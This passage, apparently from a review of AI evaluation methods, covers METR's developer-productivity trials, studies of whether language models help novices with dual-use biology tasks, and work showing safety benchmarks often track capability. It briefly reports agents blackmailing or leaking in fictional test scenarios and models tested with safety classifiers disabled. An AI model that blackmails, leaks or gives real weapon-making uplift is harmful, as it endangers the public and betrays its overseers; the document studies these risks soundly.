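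Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. In the recordings, when developers had AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking output.

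These explanations help reconcile the slowdown with models' already high scores on coding benchmarks. In preliminary tests on several of the same projects, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but typically left out required documentation or tests. In one of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, researchers found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of more recent agents' solutions that had passed a popular benchmark's automated tests. Such work can pass a benchmark that runs only those tests, but a developer still has to complete it.

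Developers mostly complied with their assignments. In screen recordings, they used AI in 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden and did not use it in 16.4 percent of those where it was allowed. If these rates held throughout, assignment changed whether developers used AI on about 78 percent of tasks, and dividing by that share would raise the estimated slowdown from 19 to roughly 25 percent. The 19 percent figure is the effect of being allowed to use AI, which is closer to what an employer controls.

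The evidence is strong for these 16 people and much weaker for developers in general. Randomizing tasks made the comparison precise, but all 246 tasks came from the same 16 people. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis published on LessWrong, estimates how much the result might change if other teams ran similar trials. If effects varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, the results could plausibly range from 55 percent less time to 193 percent more, and the probability of a slowdown would be between 66 and 79 percent. That very wide range depends on the assumption that variation in those fields applies here. Still, a speed-up elsewhere would not contradict METR's result, and Becker and colleagues say that developers could gain a lot on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

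### The second trial and the missing tasks

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, and again randomized whether developers could use AI on each task. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, with a warning that they were unreliable.

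| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. The bigger problem was which tasks and developers were missing from the trial. Developers had begun to rely on agents such as Claude Code, and many did not want to do half of their work without them. In a survey, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers declined to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

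This kind of selection makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, measured by how long it would take without AI. AI cuts 60 of those hours by 5 percent and the other 40 by half, saving 3 + 20 = 23 hours in total. If the developer submits only the first group of tasks, the trial will find a saving of 5 percent. The random assignment is still fair, and 5 percent is correct for the submitted tasks, but the saving across all the developer's work is 23 percent. A trial also underestimates the saving when the people who gain most from AI don't take part.

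Some developers also abandoned tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a more serious flaw because it makes the two groups of tasks different after randomization. If developers gave up mainly on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was, which would again hide some of AI's benefit.

METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on the speed-up. That is reasonable, but some flaws don't clearly bias the estimates downward. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished work was not always equivalent. The lower bound also has a margin of error, which includes a slowdown of 9 percent.

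METR believes that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown. The +19 percent figure comes from 16 people, and the −18 percent figure comes from the 10 of them who returned, at a third of the pay and with a different choice of tasks.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. The speed-up was 6 percent in the pooled data. It was 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. The developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25 percent. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. Under these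 assumptions, the overall speed-up was about 20 percent.

TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favor a large effect, and it gives no margins of error. The true effect could still exceed 20 percent, because the method can only use data from tasks that developers were willing to submit, and a task that takes 2 hours with AI instead of 20 is far outside the range of those tasks.

### Other ways to measure the speed-up

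It is easy to ask people how much AI helps them. In a 2026 METR survey, 349 technical workers typically believed AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The first trial gives good reason to distrust such answers, because its developers thought they had become faster when they had become slower.

METR has also analyzed records of AI use, including 5,305 transcripts of its own staff working with Claude Code, to find an upper limit on the productivity gain. Separately, Thomas Kwa of METR examined Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies individual researchers had become more than twice as productive. The gap between the two figures shows that the amount of code is a poor measure of the value of the work.

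One reason for the distance is that people change what they do when some tasks become much faster. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, a May 2026 note from METR, distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. For example, an analyst might spend nine hours cleaning data and one hour making charts. If AI makes charting ten times faster but doesn't speed up the cleaning, the old workload takes 9.1 hours, a speed-up of only 1.1 times. Because charts now take less time, the analyst starts to spend five hours on them and five on cleaning. That workload would have taken 55 hours without AI, a speed-up of 5.5 times. The gain in value probably lies between these two figures, because most of the extra charts were not worth an hour each, or the analyst would have made them before.

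A trial that randomizes whatever tasks people currently bring will therefore drift toward the new workload as AI spreads. Researchers could instead assign each developer to work with or without AI for the whole trial. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join, and differences between developers would add noise.

### A fixed task and two models

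METR's next trial gave everyone the same task again, and its control group used an older model instead of no AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the trial, a pilot in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to minimize the running time of a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training.

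People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

The design removes the two kinds of selection that undermined the previous trial. Participants can't withhold tasks because they don't choose them, and they have little reason to decline to take part because everyone gets a capable model. Everyone also works toward the same measurable result, so no one can finish faster by picking easier work. Researchers could also hide which model each person has, although regular users might recognize it.

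But the 1.8 speed-up compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If people with Opus 4.6 worked three times as fast as people without AI, the total speed-up with Fable 5 would be about 5.4. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, the total would be 1.8, and if it made the work take 20 percent longer, the total would be 1.5. The pilot's results are consistent with all three.

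The figure also comes from a single task with a clear target. A script's running time is easy to measure, so a model can try a change, check the result and try again. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong essay, supports comparing successive models but warns that such tasks may exaggerate progress. AI developers have strong reasons to train each new model on valuable work that is easy to check, and evaluators choose tasks for much the same qualities. Research also includes deciding which problem is worth eight hours, and the pilot made that choice for its participants.

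A speed-up of 1.8 compares the time needed to reach one level of performance, and the ratio could differ at a lower or higher level. It includes only active human time, so it would not reflect a difference in how long the models run unattended. It also does not mean 1.8 times as much research. If a researcher spends only a quarter of the week on work like this, finishing it 1.8 times as fast shortens the week by about 11 percent.

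METR could track progress by repeating the comparison with each new model and multiplying the ratios, as long as the task stays hard enough to show differences between models. Estimating total uplift would still require at least one comparison with people working without AI, who are now hard to recruit.

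## Measuring misuse risk with novices, on screen and in the laboratory

METR could study developers doing their real work, but researchers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they give people harmless tasks that require some of the same skills. They then compare how well people do when they have language models with how well others do when they have only the internet.

Two studies from February 2026 tested whether AI models help novices with biology tasks, and their main results seem to conflict. In one study, novices did much better with models when answering hard biology questions at a computer. In the other, novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks and were about as likely to finish the main sequence of tasks with models as without them.

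### Harmless tasks that need the same skills

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, lists what a good stand-in task needs, starting with the most important. No mistake a beginner is likely to make should produce anything hazardous. Few people should be able to do the task without AI, because a study can't detect uplift if nearly everyone in the control arm succeeds. The task should resemble what an attacker with specified resources would have to do. It should be split into segments, so that someone who fails one can still try the next, and success should depend on a measurement instead of an observer's opinion.

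The first and third requirements conflict, since the tasks most like making a weapon are also the most dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by dividing the work of making a virus into separate tasks, each with its own low-risk materials. The virus participants made does not cause disease. No one combined the tasks into a complete project, and the researchers left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

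Written plans can cover some of these missing stages. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic says it compares its models with the internet because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. The institute reviewed seven developers in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

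A plan that a grader judges workable can still fail in the laboratory. A laboratory task tests whether people can do the work, but only for the steps it includes. Neither graded plans nor laboratory tasks measure how likely anyone is to attempt an attack, so they can show a change in ability but not the whole risk.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" describes knowledge that can serve both legitimate research and weapons. Six sets were questions on subjects such as virology troubleshooting and molecular biology. The other two were longer problems for people who could program. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most of the questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

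Participants could search the internet with or without AI. When they had AI, they could also consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and check one model's answer against another's. Most earlier studies had tested one model at a time, although an attacker would have no reason to use only one.

Overall accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to over 17 percent with them. On virology troubleshooting it rose from 5.1 to 27.7 percent, and on questions about handling human pathogens from 10.4 to 41.3 percent. The scores were low partly because participants had to pick out every true statement from a list on these questions, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Participants with models also did better when partly correct answers received credit.

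Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. In virology troubleshooting, for example, the experts scored 22.2 percent. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to 90. The result therefore shows that novices with models can outscore experts who had less time to answer the same written questions.

On many of the tasks, models scored higher alone than novices did using them. In molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3 percent, while a model alone scored 49.2 percent. In ChatBench, people using GPT-4o also usually did worse than GPT-4o alone. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, on which novices with models scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. This is weak evidence that people added anything, because there were only 18 questions and a few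 participants found some of the test's questions posted in full online.

One of the programming sets came from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which reported that every AI agent tested outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. With AI models, Zhang's novices improved from 16.7 to 77.8 percent on one of these tasks and also did better on a second, but they scored zero on the third with or without AI. An agent could apparently do work that a novice could not complete by consulting models.

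The other programming set, Long-Form Virology, was the only one of the eight that showed no gain. Participants averaged 53.4 percent with models and 58.2 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models helped little because everyone was given the key scientific paper and didn't have to find it. That is plausible, but only 15 people did the task, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The instructions also accidentally omitted something the scoring rubric required, so the researchers dropped three of the ten criteria for one part.

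The small number of people also limits the other results. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered all 206 questions in the six question sets, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one condition. Asking many questions makes the comparison more precise for those ten people, but ten others might have gained much more or much less. Some participants also had experience evaluating or prompting language models, unlike most of the public.

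Novices with models were more confident than those without, and their confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better. But they were still badly overconfident. When they said they were 100 percent sure, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. Confident mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because a single one can waste days of work.

### Odds ratios and risk ratios

Zhang and colleagues report as their main result that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than controls, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the claim. But the study labels the interval as one for an odds ratio, and accuracy with models was 17 percent, only about 3.4 times the controls' 5 percent.

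The 3.4 is a risk ratio, which divides one success rate by the other. It is the same calculation as the ratio U that Vaccaro, Song and colleagues propose for harmful capability uplift. An odds ratio first divides successes by failures in each group:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it. At 5 percent, there are 5 successes for every 95 failures, which gives odds of 0.053. At 17 percent, the odds are 17 to 83, or 0.205. The ratio of the second to the first is about 3.9, and rounding in the two percentages could explain the difference from 4.16.

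Researchers often report odds ratios because logistic regression, a standard way to analyze right and wrong answers, produces them. When success is rare, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal. The more common success is, the more the odds ratio exaggerates the change in the success rate. The table shows this for an odds ratio of 4.16.

| Success rate without the model | Success rate with the model | Risk ratio |
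|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |

With a starting rate of 5 percent, the study's interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to success rates of about 12 to 27 percent, which is still a large uplift. The distinction between odds ratios and risk ratios matters most when comparing the 4.16 with results from the laboratory trial, whose main figures are risk ratios.

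### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial for Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory.

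The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing the harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked, but could not ask anyone for help or study the tasks outside the sessions.

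The control arm could use search engines, scientific papers and YouTube, but the researchers blocked chatbots and AI summaries. The treatment arm could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. All participants trained for four hours in using language models before they were randomly assigned to an arm. At the end, four people in the control arm admitted they had occasionally used AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

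Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Each participant submitted samples under a secret code, and two coordinators who took no part in the scoring collected the samples and mixed those from both arms. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial and wrote the analysis code before they learned who was in which arm. These precautions matter because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped pay for the trial, and staff from several AI companies advised on it.

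The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The trial therefore showed no sign that models made people more likely to finish, although the comparison rests on only nine successes.

The models seemed to help most with growing cells. Of the participants with models, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without (P = 0.059). If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favor would occur about 6 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit, and a test that also allowed for harm would give a P value roughly twice as high. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger (79.7 percent to 62.5 percent) and statistically significant.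 But attendance could depend on how well the work was going, so the comparison that includes everyone is more reliable.

People with models also got further into the tasks. The researchers divided the four tasks after the first into 22 steps, and a larger share of the treatment arm than of the control arm reached each step except the final one in assembling DNA. The treatment arm also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. A beginner with more than eight weeks might turn such a head start into a finished task, but the trial ended too soon to tell.

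### How much uplift the trial could have missed

The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had planned. Based on pilot work, they expected 18.8 percent of the control arm and 40.4 percent of the treatment arm to complete the central tasks, and they recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the results from 77 respondents: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues give these forecasts as 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them, which were also well above the actual results.

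With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean an increase in the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, or an increase to about 17.5 percent. The observed risk ratio for the main outcome was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or raising it to about 17 percent.

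To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI models would make people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was about 86 percent. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than a planned one, but alternative versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar averages.

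The pooled result makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled novices' success at a typical laboratory task. The models may have raised success modestly, left it unchanged, or even lowered it somewhat. The effect could also be larger on particular tasks, for people with more training, or with newer models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

An upper limit on a risk ratio can also look more reassuring than it should when a task is easy. More than half of the control arm succeeded at growing cells, so even perfect help could have raised the success rate by a factor of only 1.8. The observed laboratory gain is a risk ratio of 1.25, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8. This is still smaller than Zhang's odds ratio of 4.16, but by less than comparing 1.25 with 4.16 suggests.

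### Why the two studies differ

The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so the models apparently had the relevant knowledge. Hong's participants gave this explanation some support. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle the equipment. From the second week to the eighth, those with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without increasingly believed that AI would have helped.

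But the results by task don't fit this explanation well. Growing cells takes manual skill and the ability to recognize healthy cells, and experts had expected beginners to struggle with it. Yet the models seemed to help most with this task, and more than half of the control arm managed it without AI. Assembling DNA includes a stage that people can do entirely at a computer, where a model should be most useful, but models did not raise the completion rate.

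*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looks for the answer in the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the treatment arm as choosing the right materials for assembling DNA, but many of them had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues counted what people used in their last attempt, only 29 had both the right materials and a method that could work. The earlier count had made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, because only 12 of the 56 succeeded.

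Of those 29 participants, 12 (41 percent) succeeded, compared with 21 percent of all 56. The people who made the right choices were probably more able than the rest, so correct advice would not necessarily have brought everyone to 41 percent. Still, the models often gave wrong advice on a decision that participants had to get right to succeed, and better laboratory skills would not have fixed that. Rodriguez and colleagues work at RAND and at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization whose staff also worked on Zhang's study.

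Low completion rates explain part of the difference, because a trial with only nine successes could easily have missed a near-doubling of the completion rate. They don't explain all of it, because the main outcome and the pooled estimate both have an upper limit of 2.62, below the roughly 3.4-fold increase on written tasks. Unlike separate questions, laboratory tasks also have steps that depend on earlier ones, so a novice who chooses the wrong materials can do every later step well and still fail.

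Poor use of the models probably reduced uplift in both studies. In the laboratory, 40 percent of the treatment arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have shown the model what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This could mean that heavy use doesn't help, or that struggling participants asked more questions. Zhang's participants also scored lower than the models did alone, yet they still gained a great deal from using them, so poor use explains the difference in uplift between the studies only if it was much worse in the laboratory.

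The age of the models explains even less of the difference, because both studies used models from about the same time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Model age matters much more when applying the laboratory result today. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that stopped participants in 2025 and handle badly written prompts better. This is good reason to expect more uplift now, though only a new trial with people could measure how much.

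Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on their years in laboratories to argue that inexperience does little to prevent misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic skills. The control arm's success at growing cells supports their argument, but the low completion rate for the central tasks does not. However, eight weeks is a short time to learn laboratory skills, and a determined attacker could take longer.

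### Description or statistical power

In a small pilot at Los Alamos, ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished the three-day task. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it.

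The final chemical test, a stricter measure, found the protein in samples from only three participants in the treatment arm and two in the control arm. An expert helped participants in both arms when they got stuck, so the results don't show how far either group would have got alone.

The pilot's researchers gave up on formal hypothesis tests because, they argue, people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. A good study should record which mistakes people make, where they make them and how they use the model. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate would not have revealed that models fail novices in this way.

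The pilot also proposes choosing the sample size without a power calculation. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure, the treatment arm should have about 100 people, so that the study can detect successes that happen about 1 percent of the time. But a group of 100 would still have a 37 percent chance of producing no such success. If one person did succeed, researchers would need a comparable control arm to tell whether the model was responsible.

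The argument about variation is also weaker than it looks, because people differ just as much in medical trials, which routinely handle this by randomly assigning enough participants. The pilot's researchers say no one currently uses uplift studies to make a yes-or-no decision. But according to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's planning trials had already contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

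A success rate alone explains little, as the pilot argues. Hong's trial took the statistical approach, but its 22 recorded steps, chat logs and notebooks were at least as informative as its main outcome. These records showed that people with models got further, and Rodriguez and colleagues later used the records to find the bad advice. A study can have both random assignment and detailed records, and the records are most useful when the main result is unclear.

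The two approaches also differ in how they treat people who fail a stage. Hong's participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so differences in results on the later task partly reflect who reached it. The pilot study recommends letting everyone attempt every segment, which would show more clearly where the model helps. This would make the task less like a real project, in which failure at one stage stops the work, but a study could measure both the separate segments and the full sequence.

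The pilot study recommends saving money and time by running a few large studies with people and turning their findings into benchmarks that evaluators can give to each new model. The materials decision that Rodriguez and colleagues examined is an obvious candidate for such a benchmark. Evaluators could test whether a new model gives correct advice when a novice describes the problem badly, without waiting for another eight-week trial.

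### Later tests by AI developers

Developers have continued to run planning trials. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes one on virology. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors in their written protocols, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6, and no one produced a complete protocol. The average with Opus 4.5, the oldest of the three models, was 5.6. Since participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, either newer models don't always help more, or chance and differences between participants can shift the average by about one error. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

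These trials are hard for outsiders to assess. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers' safety reports often leave out basic details of method. They cite Anthropic's acquisition trial as an example of a valuable test that third parties need to be able to scrutinize. Because some details could help an attacker, they suggest showing those to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing that body's statement in the report.

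By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The laboratory trial of 2025 doesn't contradict the first judgment, because it tested much older models and could have missed a moderate uplift even with those.

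OpenAI has also tested a model on laboratory work without a human user. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how an outside group asked GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out a simulated project with three harmless stand-in organisms. Evaluators can repeat such a test for every release to see whether the model can choose the right action at each stage, but the test can't show whether a novice would follow the advice correctly, or what happens when real cells die for no obvious reason.

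Large hands-on trials remain rare. Hong and colleagues say earlier trials, including work by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both. Their own trial is the largest to date, and it used models that are now well over a year old.

For cyberattacks, the tests that Anthropic highlights in the same system card, such as ExploitBench, measure the model's own hacking skills. This makes more sense than it would in biology, because an AI agent can attack a practice network without a person doing any physical work. But a high score doesn't show how much the model helps a criminal beyond ordinary hacking tools, or whether a beginner could direct it to a useful target, so measuring these effects takes a trial with a control arm.

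## Designs that separate performance from risk

ExploitBench measures hacking skills, so a model with a higher score could do more to help security engineers repair a company's software and more to help criminals break into it. A similar problem arises even when no one misuses the model. A better medical chatbot gives more people the right advice, but people who trust it may check its advice less, so each remaining mistake could do more damage.

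A single score can't show whether benefit and risk have risen together. Researchers can separate them by measuring both in one trial, by testing safeguards on both legitimate and harmful tasks, or by planting errors in the AI's advice. They need targeted tests for harms too rare to appear in a trial.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Developers often publish safety benchmark results beside capability scores, but this separates risk from performance only if the two kinds of benchmark measure different things. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether they do.

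They first reduced each model's general ability to one number. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and MedQA, and put them in a matrix B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After rescaling every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, they used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the set of weights that spreads the models out most:

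capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' results. The researchers then compared the models' ranks on capability with their ranks on each safety score, using the Spearman correlation. They reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
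| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies of the kind people prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | +0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
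| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The larger model would probably also have more knowledge of biological weapons.

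Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. A high correlation suggests that ordinary progress will improve the property the benchmark measures anyway, so they would put safety research elsewhere. The property can still be important, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods misleads fewer people whatever the reason. A low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good, because random numbers would have a correlation near zero.

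Some measures mix performance and risk. Researchers often use the Brier score to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The score is the sum of calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

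*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined newer safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. More capable models completed more customer service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the researchers extended the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks, −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among 18. Correlations like these depend heavily on which models researchers include, and the correlations in the table above come from an older generation of models.

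R-Judge's main score can rank a model with some ability to recognize risk below a program that labels everything unsafe. In this benchmark, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe scores 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

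AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and counts an uncompleted task as safe, whether the agent refused it or tried and failed. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, the safest by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, which had the second-lowest GPQA score. The model may have refused the tasks, or it may have tried and failed, in which case a more skilled successor would be more dangerous. Recording refusals and failed attempts separately would show which explanation is right.

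Safety and capability can change separately, at least for agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, reports that training for safe behavior reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would predict.

### Separate outcomes in one trial

A trial with people can record benefit and harm for the same participants. In the invented RentGuide study, suppose 75 percent of tenants in the treatment arm choose the right next step, compared with 60 percent in the control arm, but 7 percent write down a deadline that is too late, compared with 4 percent in the control arm.

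The housing office could average the share of tenants with the right step and the share without a late deadline. The control arm would score (60 + 96) / 2 = 78 and the treatment arm (75 + 93) / 2 = 84. RentGuide would look clearly better, even though three more tenants in every hundred could lose their homes.

The average treats a late deadline as no worse than a wrong step. If one late deadline is instead as bad as w wrong steps, then

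net benefit = 15 − 3w

The chatbot's benefits and harms are equal when w is 5, and the harms are greater when w is higher. The office needs both figures to debate openly whether the chatbot does more good than harm.

Researchers should choose the outcomes and the method of analysis before they see the data. Otherwise they could search a long list of possible harms and report whichever suits them. Even honest researchers who test ten independent outcomes at the 0.05 threshold have a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm when the AI has no effect. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats unplanned choices in the analysis as a threat to a trial's conclusions.

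*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a series of experiments in which people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could decline any of them. In one experiment with nothing at stake, access to an AI model cut the share of questions people declined from 17 to 1 percent and raised their average confidence from 30 to 76, but the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. Measuring only how many questions people answered, or how confident they were, would have shown a benefit. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong, so the results show how people respond to bad advice, not how AI usually affects accuracy.

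Harm is usually rarer than benefit, so a trial large enough to detect the benefit can easily miss the harm. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit, a rise from 60 to 75 percent, the RentGuide study needs about 150 people per arm. It needs about 900 per arm to have the same chance of detecting the harm, a rise from 4 to 7 percent. With the planned 200 per arm, it would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the harm, and the office could truthfully report a significant benefit and no significant harm.

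A safer rule is to set a limit beforehand on the acceptable increase in late deadlines, and to approve the chatbot only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. With 200 people per arm and an observed increase of 3 points, the 95 percent interval would run from about −1.5 to 7.5 points. If the office had set its limit at 2 points, the trial would not justify approval.

### Crossing safeguards with the type of task

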